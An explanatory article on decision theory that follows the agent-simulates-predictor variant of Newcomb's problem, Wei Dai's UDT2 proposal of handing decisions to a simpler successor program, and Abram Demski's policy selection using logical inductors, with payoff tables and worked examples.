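# Handing a decision to a weaker successor when facing a predictor

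## How greater computing power can lose money against a predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies what choosing well consists in and tries to state it as a rule. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and "perhaps contains a million" (Leslie 1991). The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a very good record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

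| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in either column. But if the predictor is right, only the top left and bottom right cells can occur, and one-boxing pays $999,000 more.

An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its action causes. Its choice now can't change what is in the box, so it two-boxes. An agent using evidential decision theory considers what it should expect given that it acts in a certain way. One-boxing is excellent evidence that the box is full, so the agent one-boxes. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) introduced updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. This agent normally one-boxes too.

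Causal and evidential agents disagree about how much one-boxing, compared with two-boxing, raises the probability of a full box. Call this amount *d*. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 × *d* and gives up $1,000, so it is better exactly when *d* is above 0.001. A causal agent sets *d* to zero. An evidential agent facing a predictor that is right 90% of the time sets it to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and even a predictor that is right 51% of the time gives 0.02, well above the threshold. But *d* can change while the agent is thinking.

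### The agent that works out the forecast

In April 2010 Gary Drescher, a contributor to a private mailing list on decision theory, proposed a version of the problem in which the agent's own diligence reduces *d* to zero. Vladimir Slepnev (2011) published it with Drescher's permission in *Example decision theory problem*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, and it is known as "agent simulates predictor". In Drescher's version, the predictor relies on a high-level understanding of which decision theory the agent runs and how much computing power the agent has, rather than simulating the agent in detail. The agent runs updateless decision theory and has enough power to simulate the predictor completely.

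The agent runs the predictor's program and learns its forecast. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast is. If it is one-boxing, the opaque box is full, and two boxes pay $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 for one. If it is two-boxing, the opaque box is empty, and two boxes pay $1,000 against nothing for one. In Drescher's words, "the agent does not regard the prediction outcome as contingent on the agent's computation". Once the agent has deduced the forecast, it gives that forecast probability 1 whatever else it conditions on. That makes *d* zero, so the agent takes both boxes.

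The predictor can follow this argument too. It knows the agent's decision theory and knows that the agent will be able to simulate it, so it can conclude without running a simulation of its own that the agent will two-box. It therefore leaves the box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows the predictor forecasting two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. An agent with the same decision theory on a slower machine can do much better. It cannot finish the simulation, so it still thinks its choice bears on the forecast and one-boxes, and a predictor that understands this puts the million in the box.

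One reader of Slepnev's post objected that the set-up contradicts itself, because the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent treats the forecast as fixed regardless of its choice. The events themselves are consistent, since the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. But the agent's estimate of the option it turned down seems wrong. It concludes that one-boxing would have paid nothing, although an agent that the predictor expected to one-box would have found a million dollars in the box.

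### Counting the steps

Dai sent the same mailing list a variant that specifies how much computing power each party has, and later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In this variant, the predictor does run an exact simulation of the agent, for 10^100 computation steps. It predicts one-boxing if and only if the simulated agent announces one-boxing within those steps. The real agent then has 10^200 free steps, enough to repeat the predictor's calculation about 10^100 times.

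An agent that announces "one box" at step 5,000 gets the million. If it instead uses its computing allowance, it is still thinking at step 10^100, when the predictor's simulation of it stops without an answer, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The real agent can later repeat the simulation and learn this. It then takes both boxes for $1,000, because one-boxing would pay $0.

This last detail makes Dai's variant harsher than Drescher's problem. Drescher's predictor reasons about what the agent will finally do, so an agent could in principle simulate the predictor, still one-box, and collect the reward, provided the predictor could tell in advance that it would one-box. Dai's predictor stops looking after 10^100 steps and rewards only an early answer. Dai noted that updateless theory seems to spend too long thinking in both problems, but allowed that this similarity might be superficial.

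Thinking less does not always help either, as a companion problem of Dai's shows. The agent may choose one of a million boxes. The predictor has spent 10^100 steps forecasting the choice, using whatever shortcuts it could find, and has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to pick. The agent gets 10^100 + 10^50 steps but no copy of the predictor's program. Here the agent loses if it is easy to forecast, whereas in the two-box variant it loses if it doesn't settle on an answer that the predictor can reach in time. Dai concluded that the predictability of the computation behind a decision can matter as much as the decision itself.

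These puzzles came out of two-player games. Drescher credited Dai and others with Prisoner's Dilemma cases that showed a similar problem, then distilled it into a problem with a single agent. In Dai's case, one player must decide within 10^100 steps and the other has vastly more. The stronger player will probably work out the weaker one's move by simulation, and once it has, it defects.

Dai, commenting on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, pointed to a bargaining game as the source. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. In the telling that *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* reproduces, a human who has heard that the other player is a very powerful predictor writes 9. The updateless agent foresees the 9 and writes 1,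 since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The human earns nine times as much by being the simpler party. (In rock-paper-scissors the advantage runs the other way, and a player who can compute the opponent's move wins every round. Foresight costs money only where the other side can count on how the agent will respond to what it foresees.)

### Before and after the calculation

Logical uncertainty helps explain how an agent could think that its choice bears on a forecast already made. It means not knowing something that follows from what one already knows. For example, a person who knows the rules of arithmetic may not know whether 1,000,003 is prime, but could find out by doing the division, without any new evidence about the world. An agent that has the predictor's complete program but has not run it is similarly uncertain about the forecast, and about its own choice until it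 has finished choosing.

Two unknown results of this kind can be linked. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical deterministic programs, in which mutual cooperation pays each program 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. Neither program's action causes the other's, but the actions cannot differ because the same algorithm produces both. So the agent should compare a world in which the algorithm returns "cooperate" everywhere with a world in which it returns "defect" everywhere. The link to a predictor is looser, because a predictor need not run the agent's algorithm, but the same kind of reasoning applies. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an agent with a component that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The agent inspects the predictor's code and estimates how much more likely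 a given forecast becomes if the agent's own algorithm returns the matching answer. That estimate is the *d* in the earlier arithmetic.

Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the box is full with probability 0.95 if it one-boxes and 0.05 if it two-boxes. Then *d* is 0.9 and one-boxing is better by $899,000. If the agent then finishes simulating the predictor and finds that the box is empty, both probabilities drop to zero and two-boxing is better by $1,000. This change comes entirely from the agent's own calculation, since it has received no message and opened no box.

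Some logical uncertainty is useful to an agent. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic world, given a sufficiently accurate description of it, the statement "the agent takes action *a*" has probability zero for every action the agent will not take, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. An agent that had already deduced its own choice therefore could not compare its options evidentially. It has to be ignorant of something while it deliberates, and the question in agent simulates predictor is whether it should be ignorant of the forecast.

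Updatelessness was designed for cases where knowing more leads to worse choices, so one might expect it to solve this problem. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the ideal agent as the one whose mapping from observations to actions is best according to its prior beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy artificial agent at least $150 million, unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases it only if quite sure that the agent will pay. A causal agent would pay once the virus was released, because $100 million is less than $150 million, and the researcher foresees this and releases it. An agent that chooses among policies would refuse even if the virus had been released, because a policy of refusing keeps the researcher from releasing it.

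By the same logic, an updateless agent could one-box even if the second box were made of glass and the million were in plain view. It two-boxes once it has simulated the predictor because, under the theory in its original form, the agent sets aside what it observes but still uses everything it can prove. It therefore ignores the contents of a glass box, which it observes, but uses the output of the predictor's program, which it can prove, when it ranks its policies. As a result, it assigns the same forecast to every policy. A logically updateless agent would ignore the results of computations too, but nobody has a settled account of how to do that, since the agent needs some computation to rank policies.

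The agent also cannot leave its spare computing power idle, as a person in its place might, because the original theory has no step at which the agent considers how long to think. One change Dai listed as needed is for an agent to weigh the consequences of the time it spends on a decision as well as those of the decision itself.

Patrick LaVictoire worked out two cases in which predictor and agent both search for mathematical proofs, one using Peano arithmetic (PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers) and the other using ZFC, the stronger standard axioms for set theory. In the first case, the predictor searches for a proof in PA of what the agent will do. The agent searches in ZFC for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. ZFC proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true,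 so the agent can prove that it one-boxes exactly if PA proves that it does. One-boxing therefore guarantees the million, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, and it one-boxes. In the second case, the agent uses PA and the predictor makes a limited search in ZFC, which the agent can trace to its end. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000; if it is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent two-boxes either way, and the predictor proves this and leaves the box empty. One could argue that an agent with no proof that the predictor's axioms are even consistent is right to two-box. Still, the second agent can out-compute its predictor and gets only $1,000, while the first earns the million by proving a link between the forecast and its own choice.

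### Giving the decision away

If an agent would lose money by finishing a calculation, it could leave the choice to something that cannot finish it. In this handover, the capable agent (the parent) picks a less capable program, copy or subagent (the successor) and fixes that the successor will choose the boxes. With Dai's numbers, a parent might hand over at step 1,000 to a program that can run for at most 10^90 steps. The successor cannot repeat a calculation 10^100 steps long, so it can go on treating the forecast as linked to its choice, and it one-boxes. The predictor's simulation of the parent includes the handover and ends in one-boxing, so the box is full. Dai's 2011 proposal, an agent named UDT2 that chooses which program to turn itself into, works this way.

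But the parent has to choose the successor, and it may already know the forecast when it does. A parent that has computed the forecast can see that a two-boxing program will earn $1,000 more than a one-boxing program, and can choose the two-boxing program for that reason. The successor's ignorance doesn't help if the parent uses the forecast to choose it. Handing over the decision may also cause problems later. A program too weak to simulate this predictor will be too weak for other tasks, and a simple successor will do badly in a problem like the one with a million boxes, where the money goes to agents that are hard to predict.

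An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding, and a parent that wants to hand over its decision seems to lack this property. The handover also may not last, because a parent that keeps running may be able to take the decision back at step 10^150, when it knows that the million is in the box and that another $1,000 is beside it. An agent that is updateless only about observations has no evident reason to leave the $1,000 there.

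## The case for replacing oneself with a simpler program

Dai's 2011 proposal began with a Prisoner's Dilemma between a slow player and a fast one, which Dai called the "unintentional simulation" problem. In the version that *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reproduces, two updateless agents play once. Agent A must move within 10^100 computation steps and Agent B within 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Each knows how much time the other has.

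Dai gave this game no payoffs, but those from an earlier puzzle of Dai's work here. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects alone gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. B tries to prove what follows if it returns "cooperate" and what follows if it returns "defect". Both results depend on A's move, so B is likely to end up running A's program to find out what that move is. From then on, B treats A's move as fixed. Defecting gets B 6 instead of 5 if A cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if A defects, so B defects either way. A cannot simulate B, but it can follow this argument, so it has no reason to cooperate either, and both players get 1 instead of the 5 they could have had.

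### Choosing a program, and when to become it

Dai's remedy, UDT2, makes two changes to updateless decision theory. The first is that the agent chooses a program to turn itself into. In the original theory, UDT1, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received. In a revision, UDT1.1, it chooses a table with an output for every possible input, then looks up the output for the input it received.

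A puzzle about copies shows the difference between the versions. Someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must pick one of two options without communicating, and each gets $10 if their picks differ and nothing if they match. A UDT1 agent holding the number 1 has no good reason to prefer either option, because the better option depends on what the other copy picks. A UDT1.1 agent picks a table that assigns different options to the two numbers. Under UDT2, both copies can become the program "take the first option if the number is 1, otherwise the second". This works if each copy thinks that its choice of program is correlated with the other's, which Dai considered a reasonable assumption.

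The second change, mentioned earlier, is that the agent takes into account how long it thinks before it becomes the new program. Without this change, a UDT1 agent might prove that relying on any very long proof will leave it with only $1,000, and still go on to find a long proof and act on it.

Dai argued that an agent needs both changes anyway, the first so that it can improve itself and the second so that it doesn't waste computation. This counts in the proposal's favour, since a rule invented only to win one puzzle would be suspect. The proposal also partly answers Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) that the need for precommitments is "an expensive retreat to second-best". Under UDT2, an agent ordinarily makes any decision by turning into another program, so it is still following its theory when it does so.

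Dai sketched one way to run such an agent. Call its starting program S and its input X.

1. The agent's component for judging unproved mathematics, which Dai called the "math intuition module", runs continuously and refines its estimates.
2. Every so often the agent interrupts the module. Call the moment at which the interrupt will end *t*.
3. For every program T, the agent asks the module what would follow from the statement "S, upon input X, becomes T at time *t*", and works out the expected payoff.
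4. The agent takes the T with the highest expected payoff, runs it on X and returns the result.

One of the candidates in step 3 amounts to "let the module run for another period and ask again". The agent therefore compares further thinking with all its other options, and it stops thinking when some other program looks better than waiting. (There are infinitely many programs, so a real agent would need a shortlist. Dai did not say how to draw one up.)

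### Program K

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dai proposed that A should become a program called K. Written out with a time limit L, it looks like this:

```
K:
  run the original A for at most L steps
  run the original B for at most L steps
  if A became K and B became K, output "cooperate"
  otherwise, output "defect"
```

The first two lines run the agents as they were at the start of the game, and each run can stop as soon as the agent turns into something else. K therefore never has to run a copy of itself, which would have to run another copy, and so on. K has to recognise its own code, but a program can contain a description of itself. The limit has to be short enough for A to finish both runs within its allowance. Dai did not fix a value, but with L at 10^90 steps A would have plenty of time left.

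The third line contains the offer to B. If both agents become K in time, both copies run the same check and get the same answer, so both cooperate and each gets 5. If B does anything else, A's copy of K defects and B gets at most 1. B can no longer get 6, because the only way to make K cooperate is to become K, and then B cooperates too.

B may still simulate A, even before it has decided anything. In the original game, B learned A's move this way, and that move was the same whatever B did. Now B learns that A has become K and that A's move depends on what B becomes. Dai argues that B can then easily prove that A will defect unless B becomes K before the limit, so B's best choice is to become K at some suitable time. B needs the second change because an agent that ignored the time it spent thinking could work all this out and still miss the deadline.

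A takes little risk, because if B is an updateless agent that never replaces itself with another program, K defects and A gets 1, which it would have got anyway.

The argument doesn't establish that A and B will both arrive at K. Dai said only that it "seems plausible" that A would. If A picks a limit of 10^90 steps and B picks 10^80, they become different programs, each fails the other's test, and both defect. Similar programs have the same weakness. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a paper on games in which the players submit programs instead of moves, mentions "CliqueBots", which cooperate only with copies of themselves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that programs can cooperate without having identical code if they reason about what they can prove about each other's source code. Like K, these programs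 never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

The Prisoner's Dilemma also has one obvious deal for both players to settle on, whereas in the earlier bargaining game eleven pairs of numbers add up to exactly 10, the most the players can share. Each player in that game would like to be the first to become a program that insists on a pair that favours it. So K shows how a slow player can make a fast one's foresight harmless once both have found the same deal, but not how they find it.

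### The same procedure with two boxes

Dai wrote that UDT2 also solves the agent-simulates-predictor problem and the two computation-limited Newcomb problems described earlier, but left out the details. The working here is a reconstruction from the interrupt procedure, not Dai's own.

Suppose the first interrupt in Drescher's problem comes after 1,000 steps, before the module has had time to run the predictor's program. Suppose also that the module estimates that the opaque box is full with probability 0.95 if S becomes a program that takes one box, and 0.05 if S becomes a program that takes both. Becoming the one-boxing program then has an expected value of 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and becoming the two-boxing program has an expected value of 0.05 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $51,000.

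The remaining option is to wait. If the agent expects not to know the forecast at the next interrupt, it loses nothing by waiting, because it can one-box then. But the module might work out the forecast before that. The agent would then take both boxes, and a predictor that understood this would probably have left the opaque box empty. If the module has a 1% chance of working out the forecast, waiting is worth 0.99 × $950,000 + 0.01 × $51,000 = $941,010. Becoming the one-boxing program now is worth $8,990 more, so the agent does that. The predictor, which understands how S works, can foresee this and fills the box.

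In Dai's two-box variant, the time *t* in the statement "S becomes T at time *t*" matters more directly, because the module can infer that a program adopted after step 10^100 cannot affect the forecast.

The agent needs a very different successor in the problem with a million boxes, where it has to be hard to predict. It has 10^50 more steps than the predictor had, so it could quickly become a program that runs a calculation with no shortcuts, taking slightly more than 10^100 steps, and uses the result to pick a box. The predictor could not have finished that calculation, so its guess should be right only about one time in a million. If the reconstruction is right, UDT2 has no general preference for weak successors, because the same procedure that made the agent stop early in the other problems makes it think for as long as possible here.

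The reconstruction also shows that the handover contributes little in the two-box problems. Step 4 of the procedure runs the chosen program and returns its output. If that program is "take one box", an agent that can be relied on to stop at step 1,000 could announce "one box" itself and get the same result. The agent earns the million because it weighs what it would lose by thinking longer, which is Dai's second change. The first change, choosing among programs, is needed only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither "cooperate" nor "defect" would serve A as well as a program whose move depends on B's.

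### Four possible successors

A parent that cannot be relied on to stop may still want to leave the boxes to some other program. It then matters whether the successor gets the million because it is weak or because of the rule it follows. Suppose that the parent fixes the successor before it knows the forecast, and that the predictor can foresee both the handover and what the successor will do. (Choosing a successor after the forecast is known raises a separate problem.)

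| Successor | Does it know the forecast? | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, reasons causally | No | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Weak, updateless | No | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Hard-coded to take one box | Makes no difference | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Strong, updateless in the original form, has computed the forecast | Yes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The weak causal successor takes both boxes because its choice can't affect their contents, and it would do the same with more computing power. The hard-coded one-boxer doesn't reason about the boxes. It would take one box even if it ran the predictor's program and printed the forecast, so its payoff is $1,000,000 regardless of its computing power.

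Computing power changes the result only for the updateless successor. The weak version earns $999,000 more than the strong one because it still treats its choice as bearing on the forecast. In the earlier arithmetic, its *d* is still above 0.001.

Being slow is not enough to make even an agent of this kind one-box. In the first of LaVictoire's two cases in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent examines proofs only up to a certain length, while the predictor can search without limit. The agent one-boxes because its own axioms (ZFC) prove that the predictor's axioms (PA) are sound. An equally slow agent that reasoned only in PA would be just as ignorant of the forecast, but it would have no grounds for thinking that one-boxing pays, since PA cannot prove its own soundness. If it then found no proof about any payoff, it would take both boxes, which is the default LaVictoire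 gave the agent.

Dai had already found a game in which handing over the decision is advantageous even though the successor is no weaker than the parent. In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai imagined submitting a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against one of two programs running timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of the updateless theory. Those two programs can read the submitted program's source code, but each assigns equal probability to facing its twin and facing the submitted program. The payoffs are the 5, 0, 6 and 1 used above.

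If the submitted program reasons causally, it will defect. Each timeless program then calculates that cooperating earns 5 against its twin and 0 against the causal program, an average of 2.5, while defecting earns only 1, because its twin would reason the same way and defect too. The timeless programs therefore cooperate, and the causal program gets 6. A timeless program submitted in its place would cooperate and get 5. So even a parent that follows timeless decision theory does better by submitting a causal program, and this advantage doesn't depend on computing power.

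Yudkowsky replied that the other two programs might adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submits a causal program, to discourage people from doing so. He considered it an open problem which side gets to set its policy first. The gain from handing over a decision therefore depends on how the other players respond to the handover. Newcomb's predictor is easier for the parent to deal with because it responds only to what the successor will choose, not to why the parent picked that successor.

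Readers of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* debated a similar question using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A rock resting on the accelerator beats any intelligent driver. One commenter concluded that stupidity can be an advantage, while another answered that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose. The first commenter also conceded that making oneself dumber to gain the advantage has the same difficulties as any other attempt to precommit. The table supports this last point, since weakness can commit an updateless agent to one-boxing, but a fixed instruction works equally well.

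The best reason for a parent to prefer a weak reasoner to a fixed instruction is that the reasoner can handle cases the parent didn't foresee. Suppose the parent must choose its successor before learning how much money is involved, and the opaque box turns out to hold at most $900. A hard-coded one-boxer gets $900. A weak updateless successor can see, without knowing the forecast, that one-boxing gains at most $900 and gives up $1,000, so it takes both boxes and gets at least $1,000. With the usual amounts, it one-boxes and gets the million.

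But this advantage disappears if the parent already knows the amounts. A UDT2 agent reads its input before it chooses a program, so it can pick "take one box" when the opaque box may hold a million and "take both" when it holds at most $900. A weak reasoner is useful mainly when the parent must choose before it knows the problem, or when the problem is so complicated that the parent would probably discover the forecast while working out what to instruct. This makes the case for handing decisions to a less capable program narrower than the general idea suggests, though an agent that expects to meet many unfamiliar predictors might face such situations often.

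### An idea without a definition

In a 2011 message, Dai called UDT2 the most promising approach to fixing some of UDT1's problems, but said it was "not entirely clear yet" how to formulate it precisely. Dai had republished the message by June 2019, writing in the introduction "I'm not very happy with it currently" without explaining why.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formally defined the earlier versions, UDT1 and UDT1.1, by specifying the possible inputs and outputs, the histories that each program in the world might produce, and the utility function. UDT2 was never formally defined in this way. A full definition would have to state which programs the agent considers, how often it interrupts the module, and how the module should evaluate statements of the form "S becomes T at time *t*" when S will in fact become something else. The last of these is the hardest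 to specify, because B's decision to become K depends on what it thinks would happen if it didn't, and UDT2 leaves that judgement entirely to the module.

Dai later came to doubt the whole approach. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai was unsure whether updateless decision theory was on the right track and described most of its problems as wide open. One researcher replied that later work had tended to support the intuition behind the theory, though not any of the old attempts to formalise it. Work on agents with limited computing power continued, and *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) presented an algorithm for an updateless agent of this kind.

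Abram Demski gave a more specific diagnosis in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, which an updateless agent is supposed to avoid, so UDT2 has to choose its program early, when its beliefs may be poor. Suppose that at the first interrupt the module assigns a 50% chance to the opaque box being full, whatever S becomes. Its estimated payoff is then $501,000 for the two-boxing program and $500,000 for the one-boxing program. If its estimate for waiting is no higher than $501,000, the agent becomes the two-boxing program before it has realized that the predictor is reliable. If the module overestimates the value of waiting, the agent may keep thinking until it has computed the forecast.

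Demski requires, at minimum, that early beliefs correctly reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent doesn't commit itself too soon. Logical induction, the best available theory of logical uncertainty, gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs after a short run. Demski's compromise, policy selection, keeps UDT2's early choice but gives the agent a small, fixed amount of time to make it.

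## The case for letting an early, less informed stage choose the policy

A parent that leaves the choice of boxes to a slow program gives up whatever it could have worked out with its own computing power. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, reversed this arrangement by having a weak early stage of an agent choose for a stronger later stage. After a short run, the agent picks a rule for turning its later beliefs into an action, and after a much longer run it applies that rule.

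Making this case precise requires a model of what an agent believes after a little computation and after a lot. Demski used logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities as they run.

### Beliefs as prices

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that fact, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

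In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replace it with a weaker requirement modelled on a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proved statements, while trading programs read the prices and buy or sell shares.

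The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. ("Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of the day.)

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for digits too distant to compute. A program could sell one share for each digit at that price and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. No program can keep profiting like this forever against a logical inductor, so the inductor's price has to approach 10 cents. Prices also have to settle eventually, since a program could otherwise keep buying low and selling high, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) sketch in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

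Logical inductors learn to predict the results of long computations well before they could run them, if the results follow a pattern that an efficient program can detect. They also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, so an early stage has a reason to leave most of the thinking to a later one. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computation, and most of its guarantees are about the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is.

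### Why the latest beliefs are not enough

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent fails if it runs a logical inductor for as long as possible and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. This is the obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor, and it fails even though the predictor is no more powerful than the agent. The agent faces a long series of these problems and learns from the results. In each one, it can take 5 or 10, and it receives the amount it takes plus a much larger reward if the predictor expected it to take the 5.

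The agent also explores, occasionally picking an action at random. Without exploration, an agent that wrongly expected a disaster from taking the 10 would never take it and never discover its mistake. But the predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so the forecast is the same whether an exploring agent takes the 5 or the 10. Taking the 10 therefore always yields more in the agent's experience. The agent ends up taking the 10 almost every time and misses the large reward.

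*Predictable Exploration*, a post from October 2017, suggested basing the exploration on an earlier state of the inductor. The exploration would then look random to that early state, which it must for the early state to learn from it, but a predictor that had run for longer could predict it. The post also suggested exploring rules for choosing actions, as well as single actions. It called the result a "hackish version of logical updatelessness". Policy selection is the more fully developed version of this idea.

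### The construction

In the *n*th decision problem, the agent has time to run its inductor to day *n*. It first stops at a much earlier day, *m*, set by a slow-growing function *f*. Demski's example is f(n) = log(n). In the formulas below, ℙ_n is the state of the market on day *n*, Π_n is a set of candidate policies, U(x) is the agent's payoff in problem *x*, and E_m is an expected value calculated from the prices on day *m*.

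```
m        = f(n)
best_n   = argmax over p in Π_n of  E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )
policy_n = random(Π_n) if exploration_n, otherwise best_n
A(n)     = policy_n(ℙ_n)
```

The second line picks the policy with the highest expected payoff on day *m*. The third replaces it with a random policy on the rare occasions when the agent explores. Each policy is a program that takes a market state and returns an action, and the last line runs the chosen policy on ℙ_n, the state on day *n*. The early stage therefore chooses a program without seeing ℙ_n, but that program can use all the information in it.

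The second line is about an unspecified problem *x* because *n* may be too large for the early market to handle. If *n* is 1,000,000 and *f* is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down, then *m* is 19. On day 19 the market may not yet have a price for any statement that mentions the number 1,000,000. The agent instead asks how each policy would do in a problem for which f(x) is 19, which could be any problem from number 524,288 to number 1,048,575. It loses little by this, because the program it chooses can look up the true number when it runs. (Demski assumed an inductor that withstands even traders with exponential running time, so that its early prices for such statements would be good.)

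The set of candidates has to grow with *n*, so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it must not grow too fast. When many candidates are new and poorly understood, the market will often have overestimated the one with the highest estimate. If this happened regularly, a trading program could profit by betting against all the policies with estimates near the top. Demski argued that some rate of growth should be slow enough for a trader to do this in time, which would force the estimates to improve, but did not work out the rate.

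### Agent simulates predictor with two stages

In LaVictoire's proof-based cases, the predictor could have less computing power than the agent but stronger axioms. Demski's version needs to consider only computing power, because a logical inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger axioms. The agent runs its inductor to day *n*, and the predictor runs one to an earlier day, g(n), so the agent can compute exactly what the predictor will do. But the agent's policy is selected on day f(n), and if f(n) is small enough relative to g(n), the predictor can reproduce the computation that selected it.

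Suppose *n* is 1,000,000, the predictor stops at day 1,000 and the agent picks its policy on day 19. (Real beliefs on day 19 would be useless, so these numbers only illustrate the order of events.) One candidate policy is to take one box regardless of later prices. Another is to read the forecast from the prices on day 1,000,000 and then take whichever action pays more.

On day 19 the agent doesn't know the forecast, but it may have learned from earlier problems that the predictor's forecasts follow the policy the agent selects. It expects about $1,000,000 from the first policy and about $1,000 from the second, because the second always ends in two-boxing and the predictor can work this out. So it selects the first. The predictor reproduces this selection before it reaches day 1,000 and fills the box. By day 1,000,000 the agent can calculate that the box is full, but its policy doesn't use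 that fact, so it takes one box.

Exploration now helps the agent learn. When it happens to try a one-boxing policy, the predictor can predict this and fills the box, so the agent learns to associate one-boxing policies with full boxes. The agent that acted on its latest beliefs never got this evidence.

Demski considers two ways the predictor might fill the box. It might put in the whole million if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, or put in an amount proportional to its confidence. The agent can respond with a policy that one-boxes with some probability *q*, using statements the predictor can't settle as a source of randomness. If the predictor estimates *q* correctly, the average payoffs are as follows.

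| Probability of one-boxing | Payoff with a 95% cutoff | Payoff with a proportional box |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 96% | $1,000,040 | $960,040 |
| 94% | $60 | $940,060 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the cutoff, the best policy is to one-box just over 95% of the time and take the extra $1,000 otherwise. This earns almost $50 more on average than always one-boxing. That's a small gain for the risk, because the agent loses nearly the whole million if the predictor's estimate is slightly too low. With the proportional box, every percentage point of two-boxing removes $10,000 from the box and adds only $10 on average, so the agent should always one-box.

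The predictor in this set-up is imperfect. Demski claims only that if the agent settles on one-boxing or two-boxing, the predictor eventually forecasts this choice correctly every time.

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic and a predictor that also assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. If the agent stopped its search for proofs early, it could prove that one-boxing now would give the predictor a short proof to find, and it would get the million. But the agent needs an inductor rather than just a shorter search, because a shorter search would make it stop early in every problem, including those where thinking longer helps.

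The agent would have to stop early enough that the predictor can still prove what the agent does, but late enough that the agent has checked that the predictor's limited search never reaches a false result. The comment argues that such a point is very unlikely to exist, because Löb's theorem, in a version for limited proofs, restricts what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. An inductor can come to trust the predictor from experience, without a proof, so it is much more likely to have a suitable time to stop.

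### Paying for a digit of π

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, tests whether an agent will pay for a reward it already knows it will not get. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), an agent that knows the rules faces a perfect predictor, which tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing if not.

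Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so causal and evidential agents refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays.

A logical coin replaces the toss with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. Suppose the predictor asks for $10 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays $100 to an agent that would have paid the $10 had the digit been even. An updateless agent in the original form could calculate the digit, find that it is even, and refuse to pay, just as it two-boxes after calculating a forecast.

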